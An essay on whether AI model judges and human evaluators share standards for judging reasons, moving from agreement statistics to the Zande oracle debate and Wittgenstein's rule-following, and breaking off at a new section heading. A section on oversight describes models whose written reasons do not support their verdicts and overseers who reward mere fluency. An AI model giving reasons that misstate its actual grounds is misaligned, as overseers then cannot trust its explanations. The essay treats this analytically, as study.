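# Whether AI systems and human evaluators can share standards for judging reasons

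## What it means to share a standard for judging reasons

A person's standard for judging reasons is the set of criteria, or features, that they count for or against a reason. Teachers, courts and mathematicians all have such standards. Whether an AI system can share a person's standard became a practical question once people started checking the reasons AI systems give and using language models, called model judges, to grade human work. In cross-evaluation, people assess a model's judgements and the model assesses theirs. This only makes sense if the people and the model apply roughly the same standard, and matching grades are weak evidence that they do.

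In an invented case, a psychology student argues that a memory course probably works because people who took it scored higher afterwards. A lecturer and a language model both give the essay 65 out of 100. The lecturer's mark depends on one paragraph, where the student notices that the study had no control group. The model's mark depends on well-built sentences and a wide vocabulary. When someone deletes that paragraph and smooths the transition, the lecturer's mark drops to 52 and the model's stays at 65. The two had verdict agreement on the original essay, meaning they gave it the same grade on whatever grounds, but they lacked agreement in grounds, which requires the same features of the case to affect both judgments.

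Human markers and AI models may weigh some features of real essays differently. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked, and had three models mark them again. They measured 33 features of each text, condensed these into six components, and tested which components predicted the marks. Length, information density and rich vocabulary predicted both human and machine marks. Sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' combined mark but had no detectable relation to the human mark. However, the estimate for human marks is imprecise, and a weight as large as the models' is right at the edge of the range the data allow. These patterns across hundreds of essays also don't explain why any single essay got its mark.

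### How a language model comes to judge reasons

Most of what a model draws on when grading comes from text that people wrote. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of this text. The text includes book reviews, marked essays, court judgments and online arguments in which one person tells another that a conclusion doesn't follow. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn patterns in what people praise and fault. It will also learn patterns in things that merely tend to accompany praise, such as polished prose.

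In a later stage, people or another model compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Training on these ratings also passes on the raters' criteria, including criteria they would disown if someone pointed them out. Some developers also train models specifically for grading. One, Prometheus, learned from synthetic feedback data. According to *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), Prometheus's scores correlated at 0.897 with those of human evaluators when its prompt included a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each.

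Usually someone puts a rubric and a piece of work into a model's prompt and asks for a score, without giving the model special training. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) includes such a prompt for an exam task in which American students answer an email in Chinese. The prompt describes levels from 0 to 6 for task completion, delivery and language use, and illustrates them with sample answers. For instance, an email that addresses the topic directly but may be incomplete gets a 3.

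Marking results from Corsi and colleagues cast doubt on whether a rubric given to a model becomes the model's standard. They tried 27 versions of the prompt on each model, some with the university's full marking criteria, some with a condensed version and some with none. The full rubric helped no model, and it raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, though they did include figures on how often the university awarded each grade. This suggests that these models already had something that worked as a marking standard, whether or not it was a good one, and that the written criteria did little to improve on it.

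### Four things two judges can share

Two judges can share verdicts, stated criteria, a way of applying those criteria to new cases, and an understanding of what the practice is for. They can share any one of these without sharing the next. A practice here is an established shared activity, such as proving theorems or judging lawsuits, with its own ways of telling good work from bad.

People in law and politics routinely agree on a verdict without sharing the criteria behind it. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of people who all want to protect endangered species. Some think we have obligations to nature as such, others care about ecological stability, and others hope that obscure species will yield medicines. They can all support the same law. Sunstein thinks courts depend on agreements like this, because judges have to decide many cases quickly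 alongside colleagues who disagree with them about fundamentals. Agreeing on different grounds is therefore not a problem in general, but we can't use the earlier agreement to predict how these people would vote on a species that has no medical use and whose loss would barely change its ecosystem.

People can just as easily agree on criteria and then disagree about cases. In another of Sunstein's examples, people who accept that murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Two lecturers may likewise agree to reward critical analysis when marking, but one gives credit for any objection the student raises and the other only for objections that threaten the conclusion. Sharing a standard therefore means holding the same criteria and applying them alike to cases neither judge has seen before. Using unseen cases matters especially for models, because their training text may have included a familiar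 case along with its verdict.

Judges seem able to apply criteria alike without knowing what the criteria are for, at least for a while. Sunstein gives the example of disability benefits, where officials can agree on who meets a precisely written definition of disability without any theory of which disabled people deserve what. Similarly, two markers might both give credit for a considered objection, one because a good objection tests whether the conclusion survives and the other because it is on the marking list. Their marks agree on ordinary essays until students work out what earns credit and start adding feeble objections that they refute in a line. The marker who knows what objections are for then stops giving credit for these, while the other carries on until somebody amends the list.

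There is no sharp boundary between sharing a standard's purpose and applying the standard in the same way, because given enough unusual cases, an evaluator who doesn't share the purpose will apply the standard differently. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain criteria are internal to a practice, so nobody can fully state or apply them without knowing how people carry on the practice.

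### Understanding a reason and accepting it

A reason is intelligible to somebody who can see why it counts as a reason for the other party. Accepting it is a further step. Political philosophers have worked out this distinction in some detail, because they want to know which reasons can justify a law to people with very different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out conditions of increasing strength:

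- A reason is intelligible if other people regard it as justified for the person who gives it, by that person's own standards.
- It is accessible if they regard it as justified for that person by standards everybody has in common.
- It is shareable if they regard it, by those common standards, as justified for everybody.

People can understand a standard for judging reasons without accepting it. An atheist can see that a believer's argument from scripture is careful by the believer's standards and still not be persuaded. If a model marks an essay down for contractions because its rubric asks for formal English, a lecturer can see why contractions count under that rubric and may still think they shouldn't. People also often accept a judgment they don't understand, as when a patient takes a specialist's word about a scan.

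The definitions don't specify how detailed the shared standards must be. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* takes up the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that people might agree on a list of values, on a rough order of priority among them, or on the exact rate at which to trade one off against another. If they agree on exact rates and on the facts, they have nothing left to disagree about. Similarly, I think two competent lecturers will hardly ever share a marking standard if that requires identical weights for every criterion, but nearly all will if it requires only the same headings. "Applying criteria alike" has to mean something between these, and how strict it is depends partly on how much variation among competent people one will accept.

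### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually report how far two judges agree as a single number. The simplest is the percentage of cases on which they give the same verdict, but some matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose judges A and B each sort the same 100 arguments into good and bad:

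| | B says good | B says bad |
|---|---|---|
| A says good | 40 | 20 |
| A says bad | 10 | 30 |

If two judges, A and B, each rate 100 arguments as good or bad and agree on 70, their observed agreement is 0.70. A calls 60 of the arguments good and B calls 50 good. If their verdicts were independent, both would say good in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases and both would say bad in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the judges' agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

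Percentage agreement can considerably overstate how well a model judge matches human evaluators. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers for which human experts had recorded their preferences. The model with the highest kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, matched the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. The correction for chance explains only part of that gap, since 84.9% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.70. The percentage also excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

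Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can be low when one verdict dominates, even if the judges mostly agree. Suppose two judges agree that 90 of 100 arguments are good, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten bad. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

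Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle, but it handles any number of judges and, on a graded scale, can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For the table above it gives 0.397, almost the same as kappa. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) applies it to larger groups, in a small study where three people and three model judges scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. For scores of how comprehensive the reasoning was, alpha was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the people. Each model's scores correlated weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models consistently followed a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the three people barely agreed with each other, so any judge would have had trouble matching their average.

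A correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together, so it stays the same even if one judge marks everything ten points lower. Han and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 0.3 points below people throughout, which could reach a correlation of 0.95 with a kappa of only 0.45. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found a related fault in real models. The 18 models it tested put 1,000 student essays in roughly the same order as human raters did, but bunched their scores in the middle. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

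None of these statistics can show agreement in grounds, because they are calculated only from the scores. The lecturer and the model from the invented example could mark a hundred essays and reach a kappa of 0.9, and so could two lecturers who look for exactly the same things.

Finding out what grounds judges use requires changing a feature and seeing whose verdict changes. Norman and colleagues changed the order in which two answers appeared. Two of their models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated, but each noticeably favored one position, which no rubric counts as a merit. People also judge on questionable grounds. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, essay length still correlated at 0.64 with the human scores after the researchers controlled for the models' scores. Longer essays may have been better in ways the models missed, or the raters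 may have been partly rewarding length.

The evidence so far is discouraging for the seemingly easier route of asking both judges to write down their reasons. Hua and colleagues had seven models and a human rater score 30 of the Chinese emails, and measured how similar the models' written reasons were to the rater's. Their discussion links matching scores to more similar reasons, but their tables show the opposite for six of the seven models, whose reasons were closer to the rater's when the scores differed by one point than when they matched. I wouldn't conclude much from the reversal with so few emails, but it doesn't support the idea that equal scores come with equal reasons.

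The reasons a model writes down can also differ from the ones that produced its answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, used a separate program to infer a verdict from the written reason alone. When a judge's verdict differed from the human one, the program recovered the judge's verdict only about 66% of the time. The program also makes mistakes with human reasons, inferring the correct verdict from 81 to 88% of them in most languages, so its errors account for part of the shortfall. The rest suggests that quite a few written reasons do not support the verdicts they accompany.

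### Why this matters for overseeing AI

An overseer's approval of a model's reasons is evidence that the reasons are good only if the overseer's criteria track what makes them good. Suppose an overseer judges 100 reasons, half of them good, by their fluency. All the reasons are fluent, so the overseer approves 45 of the good ones and 45 of the bad ones. Half of the approved reasons are good, the same share as before the review. A second overseer approves 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, so three quarters of the approved reasons are good. If developers then train the model on the first overseer's approvals, its reasons will become more fluent.

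Adding a second model as a check helps less than one might hope. In the marking study by Corsi and colleagues, all three models missed the human mark in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed most with one another at the university where they agreed least with the human markers. Human error may explain some of this, since each assignment had only one official mark, and a wrong mark would make all the models look wrong together. Even so, agreement among the models did not indicate that their marks were right.

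*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and models both spell out their purposes, assumptions, evidence and inferences, and that feedback go beyond approval to name the faulty part, such as a wrong assumption or a missing consequence. The paper presents no data on this design, but the design would at least record the overseer's criteria so that others could question them.

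That still leaves open what makes a reason good, apart from a particular overseer's approval. This is easy to say for arithmetic. But if the criteria are internal to a practice, an outsider may be unable to say what makes a reason good, and it is unclear whether a language model counts as an outsider.

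## The Zande poison oracle and whether standards of reasoning belong to a practice

For sixty years philosophers have argued about whether outsiders can judge the reasoning of people whose practices they don't share. Their usual example is the poison oracle of the Azande, who live around the watershed between the Nile and the Congo. The Azande gave poison to chickens to answer questions, including who was a witch or an adulterer. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s and published a study of their witchcraft beliefs in 1937. The philosopher Peter Winch, who had no first-hand experience of Zande life, used that study to argue that criteria for good reasoning are internal to practices and get their meaning from them.

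### Consulting the oracle

Azande blame witchcraft for most serious misfortunes, but they also know about ordinary causes. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, gives the example of a granary that collapses on a man because termites have eaten its supports. Azande agree that the termites brought it down, and they use witchcraft to explain why it fell while that man was resting under it. A boy with a festering foot reasoned the same way when Evans-Pritchard told him he had hit a tree stump through carelessness. The boy agreed that the stump had grown there naturally, but he said that he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and that most cuts heal quickly. He therefore blamed witchcraft for both the injury and the festering.

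The Azande consult oracles to find out who is responsible for a misfortune, and the poison oracle has the most authority. Evans-Pritchard (2005), in *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*, the Portuguese edition of the 1937 study, describes a consultation. The poison, *benge*, is a red powder made from a forest creeper, with properties similar to those of strychnine. An operator, often a boy between 12 and 16, mixes it with water and squeezes the liquid into a young bird's beak. For several days beforehand, the operator must avoid sex, fish, elephant meat, hashish and two sticky vegetables. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, shows an operator named Bandutua at work while the questioner sits nearby.

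The questioner talks to the poison inside the bird, setting out the facts as carefully as he would in a prince's court. He repeatedly tells it to kill the bird if the accused man committed adultery and to spare the bird if the man is innocent. For an important matter, he then needs a second bird, with the instruction reversed. If the first bird dies, the verdict is guilty, and the questioner tells the poison to spare the second bird if that verdict was true. If the second bird dies too, the verdict is void and the men have to ask again another day.

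By Evans-Pritchard's estimate, the two tests contradict each other about half the time. Chance would produce much the same result. If a fraction p of birds die whatever the question, the probability that two birds meet the same fate, and so give contradictory answers, is

p² + (1 − p)²

This is never less than one half, and it equals one half when half the birds die. In the two sessions that Evans-Pritchard records bird by bird, 8 of the 16 birds died, which is a small sample but fits his estimate. The first and second tests seem to agree no more often than two coin tosses would, which corresponds to a kappa of about zero.

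Europeans who heard about the oracle often suspected the operator of cheating. Evans-Pritchard thought they misunderstood what people wanted from it. A man who believes that a witch is threatening his life would only harm himself by rigging the answer. The operator also works in full view of the others, and if he is a boy he usually has no stake in the question. Azande also don't think of *benge* as a poison in the European sense. When Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen if a bird that ought to live were given dose after dose, one man supposed that it would burst sooner or later.

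### Explaining the oracle's failures

At one session a man called Bamina wanted to know whether he would die if he moved to another settlement. The first bird lived, which meant he would not die. The second bird also lived, which contradicted the first result. Somebody suggested the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another man thought it had foreseen some misfortune short of death and was warning Bamina in the only way it could.

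Evans-Pritchard lists eight standard explanations for the oracle's failures. The collectors may have picked the wrong creeper, or somebody may have broken a taboo. Witchcraft or sorcery may have interfered. The owners of the forest or the ghosts of the dead may be angry. The poison may be too old or overused. Since most of these explanations rely on the same ideas as the oracle, a failure tends to strengthen belief in witchcraft and taboos. The choice of questions also helps protect the oracle from being proved wrong. A man who is told that he will die if he builds a house in a certain place builds it somewhere else, and never finds out whether the warning was true.

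Azande test each new batch of poison, and they eventually discard one that keeps killing every bird or spares them all. Sometimes they check a doubtful batch with an absurd question, telling it to kill the bird if the speaker is going to fly up and spear the moon that day. If the bird dies, they judge the batch bad. Evans-Pritchard thought that these tests gave the Azande all the evidence they needed against the oracle as a whole. They never used it that way, because they doubted particular batches and not oracles in general. In his view, they reasoned very well within their beliefs but had no other ideas from which to reason against those beliefs.

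### Why one witch doesn't make a clan of witches

Azande believe that witchcraft is a physical substance in the belly, which sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. If an autopsy finds the substance in one man, it seems to follow that every man in his clan has it, because clan members trace their descent through men. By the same reasoning, an autopsy that finds nothing should clear them all. If a clan had one result of each kind, this reasoning would imply both that all its men are witches and that none of them are.

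Evans-Pritchard found that Azande understood this argument but rejected its conclusion. They suspected only a proven witch's closest relatives on the father's side, and those relatives could reply that the man must have been illegitimate and so had never belonged to their clan. Azande also thought that a person could carry the substance all his life without it becoming active, in which case they hardly counted him as a witch. The general question rarely came up, since Evans-Pritchard reports that "no one asks the oracles whether so-and-so is a witch". People asked instead whether he was harming a particular person at the time.

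His explanation was that Azande had no theoretical interest in the subject. He wrote in the 1937 book, as quoted by the anthropologist La Fontaine, that the Zande "actualises these beliefs rather than intellectualises them". Some philosophers see a more familiar puzzle here, the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. People everywhere reject that conclusion without being able to say which step was wrong, so the Azande may not be unusual in rejecting theirs.

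The Azande did respond to other contradictions. When a man died, his family used magic to kill the unknown witch responsible. The family of whoever died next might blame witchcraft for that death and avenge it in turn, so one death counted as both a just punishment and a murder. Evans-Pritchard put this to a prince named Gangura, who smiled and admitted that the system was not perfect. Others suggested that a prince would secretly refuse to let the second family take revenge. These people could recognize an inconsistency and try to repair it, though it didn't trouble them much.

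### Winch's argument

Winch had worked out the basis of his argument in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), before he wrote about the Azande. He held that a social scientist can't say what people are doing, or when they are doing the same thing twice, without drawing on those people's own concepts. Lars Hertzberg explains in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement* that an observer may still conclude that participants misunderstand their own activity, but has to show that their account conflicts with other things they understand about their lives.

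Winch's 1958 book extends this to logic using a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles writes down the rule that permits the step, but the tortoise adds it to the premises and still refuses, and the same happens with every further rule. Winch inferred that learning to reason means learning to do something, which fitted Wittgenstein's view that a rule can't settle its own application. He concluded that criteria of logic arise from ways of living and make sense only within them. In his view, a scientist who ignores a properly conducted experiment is illogical, and so is a believer who hopes to overpower God, but science and religion as wholes are neither logical nor illogical.

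The story doesn't give enough support for the last step. Even if everyone learns to infer by doing it alongside other people, they might all learn the same basic inferences. People learn to walk in much the same way, and they don't end up walking differently in each society.

In his 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society" (translated into Spanish as *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*), Winch discusses the oracle and accepts most of what Evans-Pritchard says, including that Azande are as intelligent as Europeans. But he objects to the claim that scientific ideas agree with objective reality while magical ones do not. Scientists can check a hypothesis by experiment, but they have to describe the result in the terms of their science. An untrained visitor could watch a whole physics experiment and be unable to report what it showed. Saying that science as a whole agrees with reality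 and the oracle doesn't would require a way to check both from outside. Winch thinks Evans-Pritchard never says what that check would be.

Winch also thought that Evans-Pritchard had misread what the oracle was for. The Azande seem to ignore their own results if we treat a consultation as an experiment. According to the sociologist Steven Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch denied that Zande ideas about witchcraft were a theory to be tested by experiment. He thought the European was mistaken in "pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go – to a contradiction". Zande rites may instead express an attitude to misfortune and give people a way of dealing with the resentment it causes. This reading fits what happens after an accusation. The accused man says he is sorry and knew nothing about it, then blows water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, which normally ends the matter.

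Winch thought the Azande had to be consistent too, because nobody could recognize a way of thinking as rational without some demand for consistency. But he thought we learn "nothing in particular about what is to count as consistency" from that demand, and have to look at how people live to find out. The two-bird test illustrates both points. The men don't tolerate contradiction there, since they throw out the verdict when the results conflict. Yet an outsider who knew only that they wanted two matching results would probably take two dead birds as confirmation, when the men actually treat that outcome as a conflict.

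His reading works better for the clan argument than for the oracle. Azande could leave the general theory of inheritance alone because nothing they did depended on it. But they relied on the oracle for facts, whatever else it did for them. When they asked it whether a man had slept with somebody's wife, they wanted to know whether he had, and in earlier times a prince's court would have acted on the answer. Evans-Pritchard also reports that Azande noticed false predictions as readily as Europeans did and agreed that these errors needed explaining.

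### Whether this is relativism

A relativist, in the sense used here, thinks that a belief is true, or a reason good, for a society whenever that society accepts it. Many readers have taken Winch for a relativist, but he explicitly rejected the view. He says that it must be possible to check people's ideas against something independent of them, and that giving this up would lead to the extreme relativism of the Greek philosopher Protagoras, for whom each person was the measure of what is true. Religious believers, for instance, learn what it means to call God real by taking part in a religious tradition, but it doesn't follow that God is whatever a believer says.

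The same goes for witchcraft, since a man can believe he is bewitched and be wrong by the oracle's verdict. Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, explains this by looking at how people use the word "real". A real five-pound note is not a forgery, and a real leg is not an artificial one. In each case the contrast determines what we check. Azande contrast people who are really bewitched with people who only seem to be, and they check by consulting the oracle.

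Winch even allowed that some magic is irrational. The black mass, for example, distorts the Christian mass and makes sense only to people who know the original. Christianity also condemns it, which provides a standard for calling it irrational. Zande magic doesn't distort another Zande practice, and Winch thought that an outsider who called it irrational would have to explain by what standard.

This leaves open what to say when two practices, each with its own checks, give conflicting answers. Suppose a doctor says a man died of meningitis and nothing else, while his family say that meningitis killed him because of witchcraft. If both are right, Winch looks like a relativist after all, but if only the doctor is right, Evans-Pritchard was entitled to say so. Winch could reply that they are answering different questions, but the doctor's "nothing else" rules out witchcraft. Winch's readers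 disagree about his answer. In Lukes's summary, Winch faults Evans-Pritchard for assuming that "the European is right and the Zande wrong". Hertzberg thinks we can call many Zande ideas wrong, provided we don't infer that Azande are bad at thinking. Hertzberg's version is easier to defend, but Evans-Pritchard could have agreed with nearly all of it.

### Extending one's own idea of what makes sense

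Europeans who classify every practice as either science or failed science can't make good sense of the oracle. Winch thought they should extend their own idea of intelligibility to accommodate it. They may be able to start from practices in their own culture, such as two that Sharrock mentions: praying for God's help and attaching importance to wedding rings. Someone who loses a ring may be far more distressed than its price would explain and refuse an identical replacement, and nobody attributes this to a false theory about gold. Noticing this makes it easier to see what a Zande rite might be doing, even if the comparison isn't exact.

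The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought this approach couldn't work, and Winch was answering his criticism of the 1958 book. MacIntyre argued that any explanation of why people treat certain criteria as rational has to begin with the fact that the criteria are rational. He concluded that "we cannot explain social behaviour independently of our own norms of rationality". Hertzberg (2017) writes in *Giving Hostages to Irrationality?* that MacIntyre thought that if standards were purely local, nobody could understand a society with different standards or criticize the standards of their own. Both consequences seem false, since Evans-Pritchard understood a great deal about the Azande and Gangura could see what was wrong with the system of revenge.

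Winch replied that criteria are open-ended. In Sharrock's words, they "do not embody an advance assessment of every possible case". An unfamiliar case can make people reconsider what their criteria require, and in doing so they may change the criteria as well as their view of the case. This leaves room for criticism and for learning from strangers. Hertzberg also points out that MacIntyre's phrase "our own norms" is ambiguous, since it could mean the norms that Europeans happen to have or rationality as such. On the first reading, MacIntyre's standard is as local as anyone's, and on the second, he would need to show that European norms are the rational ones.

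Openness makes it harder to say what sharing a standard involves, because the criteria may not yet settle the unseen cases that are supposed to test whether it is shared. If two judges disagree about such a case, one may be mistaken, or each may have extended the criteria reasonably. To tell which, they would have to explain their extensions to each other and see whether either could accept the other's as a continuation of the same practice.

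### A common core of reasoning

Martin Hollis and Lukes argued in two 1967 papers that some standards of reasoning must be the same everywhere. Hollis imagined an anthropologist who has to learn a language without an interpreter. The anthropologist notices what people say when a brown cow walks past and guesses that they are talking about the cow. This works only if the people generally see what the anthropologist sees and say what they believe. Hollis called this initial stock of shared beliefs a bridgehead, because every later translation depends on it.

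Elementary logic belongs to the bridgehead as well. If people readily assert both a sentence and its supposed denial, the word the anthropologist translated as "not" probably means something else. Evidence that a people lack basic logic is always better evidence of a bad translation. Donald Davidson later used a related argument against the idea of radically different conceptual schemes.

Lukes separated universal criteria, such as truth and non-contradiction, from criteria that depend on context. A verdict might satisfy every Zande rule about evidence and still be false, because truth doesn't depend on those rules.

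The oracle supports part of this. The questioner couldn't reverse the instruction for the second bird unless he understood negation much as Europeans do. But an outsider couldn't use shared logic alone to decide whether "a witch's sons are witches" is a strict law or a rule of thumb, and the clan argument depends on that choice. Winch had already accepted that consistency matters everywhere, so his disagreement with Hollis and Lukes is partly about how much the common core of logic can settle. They thought it was enough to support judgments about foreign beliefs, while he thought those judgments depended mostly on other things.

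### Traditions that can lose by their own standards

MacIntyre later came closer to Winch. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he argued that standards of reasoning belong to traditions, and that nobody can judge between traditions from a neutral position outside all of them. He still thought one tradition could defeat another, but somebody first has to learn the rival tradition's language as a "second first language", the way a child would, without translating everything back. That person can then see which ideas don't translate and which problems the rival has failed to solve by its own standards.

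If those problems persist, the tradition enters what MacIntyre called an epistemological crisis. A rival tradition may then be able to solve them and explain why the older one was bound to get stuck. If it does, followers of the older tradition have good reason, by their own standards, to adopt the rival. In a 1977 essay, MacIntyre gave the example of Galileo, whose work explained the failures of medieval physics as well as improving on it.

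To defeat the oracle in this way, a critic would have to argue from things that Azande already care about, such as the frequent contradictions between first and second birds. Evans-Pritchard doubted this would work, because he thought that any objection put into Zande terms would end up supporting the beliefs it was meant to refute. In *Witchcraft* he suggested that Africans would give up such beliefs only when the institutions around them decayed. This decay had already begun, because colonial courts no longer accepted the oracle's verdicts. On MacIntyre's account, this is different from a defeat in argument, because a government can get people to stop consulting an oracle by making it useless in court, without showing them that it was unreliable.

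### Individual responses, and Lambek's objection

Hertzberg argues that criteria exist only through the responses of the particular people who apply them. Talk of a "Zande standard" can obscure this by making it sound as if the Azande all applied one set of rules. If something other than people's responses determined how each local criterion applied, it would have to be a universal logic, and the criteria would no longer be local. The men who watched Bamina's birds give an idea of what he means, since they knew the same rules but read the same result differently. Still, individuals can't decide just anything. When contradictory answers came up about avenging a man called Magadi, someone suggested that his death from leprosy shouldn't be avenged at all, but the others rejected the idea.

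Understanding also varies within a society. A visitor to a football match can learn the rules, and there are standards for judging whether they have. Seeing why anyone cares about the game is a personal response, and Hertzberg doubts that any standard applies to it. His wife had to play hockey at an English school, where she and some of her friends wanted only to avoid being hit by the ball. They belonged to the culture and took part in the practice, but a foreign enthusiast might have understood better what people saw in it.

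In *The Wrong Question?*, the anthropologist Michael Lambek (2023) argues that much of this debate starts from an error of grammar, because asking whether a practice is rational is rather like asking whether a poem is valid. He accepts that abstract logic is universal. In his fieldwork on spirit possession in Mayotte, an island in the Indian Ocean, none of his misunderstandings turned out to be about reasoning. But the people he studied were mostly not making arguments. A spirit that possessed one of his friends once asked Lambek to warn her about men who approached her in the fields. When he did, she told him how she had narrowly escaped an assault. The warning let her talk about something the spirit had avoided raising with her husband, which an analysis of the warning's logic would have missed.

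Lambek adds that people everywhere sometimes mistake their own poetry for proof, which limits his objection. When a court convicts a man of adultery because a chicken died, it offers the death as a reason, and the man can fairly ask whether that reason is a good one. The objection therefore has more force against judgments of whole practices than against judgments of particular reasons. Winch made a similar point in 1958 about science and religion.

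### What the positions predict

If two groups exchanged written lists of their criteria and then judged each other's reasons in new cases, Winch would expect them to do well on routine cases and go wrong where a judge has to know what the verdicts are for. He would expect taking part in the other group's practice to help more than a longer list. Hollis and Lukes would expect the groups to still agree about plain observations and simple inferences, and would treat any apparent disagreement there as a reason to check the translation.

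MacIntyre's early position implies that each group can make sense of the other's reasons only by its own norms of rationality, and must attribute the rest to something like habit or error. His later position implies that a group that learns the other's language properly may find faults the other has to admit, but may equally find that its own tradition is the one at fault. If Hertzberg is right, members of the same group will also differ over new cases, so an outsider can't expect to agree with all of them. Lambek would look for false disagreements wherever one group judges a remark as an argument when the speaker was using it for something else.

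Language models are an unusual group to compare with people, because they have learned from a vast written record of human practices but have taken part in few of them. Winch's account suggests that they will handle familiar cases well but make strange mistakes when a new case depends on what the practice is for. Hollis and Lukes give more reason than Winch does to expect people and models to agree on elementary logic, even where they disagree about what makes a good essay or a fair verdict.

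## Whether a language model follows the rules of the practices it writes about

People learn most rules from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as action that something general both guides and constrains. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work Winch relied on, asked how examples could supply this general thing. The same question arises for a language model that learns from human judgments how to judge essays or arguments. It is also unclear whether such a model follows the rules of the practice or only produces what someone following them would.

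### The pupil who writes 1004

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil who is learning to write series of numbers. As Ginsborg explains in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, the pupil starts by copying the numerals 0 to 9, at first with the teacher guiding his hand. Eventually he learns to respond to "+2" by writing 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. He does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he got them all right.

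If we number the terms from 0, the teacher's rule makes term n equal to 2n. The pupil's answers fit a different rule:

term n = 2n, for n up to 500

term n = 4n − 1000, for n above 500

Both rules give 1000 for term 500, but for term 501 the teacher's rule gives 1002 and the pupil's gives 1004. The change could also come after any later term N, with 4n − 2N as the second formula. There are infinitely many such rules, so however many examples the teacher adds, some of these rules will fit them all.

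The teacher could state the rule in words, but the pupil would also have to apply those words to new cases. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", and so on. The pupil might also understand "always do the same thing" differently from other people.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the example into a puzzle about what anybody means by anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines "quaddition" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both operations, so they can't show that she meant addition by "plus" and should now say that 68 + 57 is 125. Her dispositions, meaning what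 she would answer if asked, don't settle it either, because some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them. Her dispositions also don't establish what she ought to answer, as a rule would.

Kripke thought it would be insane to conclude that nobody means anything. The philosopher John McDowell thinks the puzzle comes from looking for the rule from outside the practice. In his view, people who take part in a practice such as counting by twos can simply know which rule somebody is following, though an outsider couldn't work it out from the numbers alone. Ginsborg thinks McDowell's account gets the order wrong, because children learn to continue a series before they grasp its rule. A child can see that 1002 fits what came before without first having "add 2" in mind.

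### Correction and agreement

Wittgenstein also considered a case where nobody could correct the learner. *Alone Together* (Beran, 2026) discusses his example of a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation comes back. The diarist can't define "S" or point to the sensation, and has no way to tell whether it is the same one or only seems to be. Whatever seems right to the diarist will count as right, so Wittgenstein thought we can't talk about "right" here at all. The pupil's case is different because other people apply a standard by which he can be wrong.

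Correction works only if the people doing it mostly respond alike. Wittgenstein held that people who share a language need to agree in judgments as well as in definitions. Two people might explain "red" with the same color sample, but if one called grass red and the other didn't, they wouldn't share the word. Kripke made this agreement central to his own solution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he thought we can say that someone means green by "green" if we see that they use the word as we do.

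Wittgenstein said that people agree in their form of life, not in their opinions, so this agreement doesn't mean that the majority decides what is true. A form of life is the background of shared activities and reactions that gives words their use. Two jurors can disagree about whether a witness lied and still agree about what lying is and why it matters in a trial. People have some of these shared reactions without being taught, such as following a pointing hand from wrist to fingertip, as most people do. Wittgenstein compares his pupil to somebody who naturally looks from fingertip to wrist.

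### A model in the pupil's place

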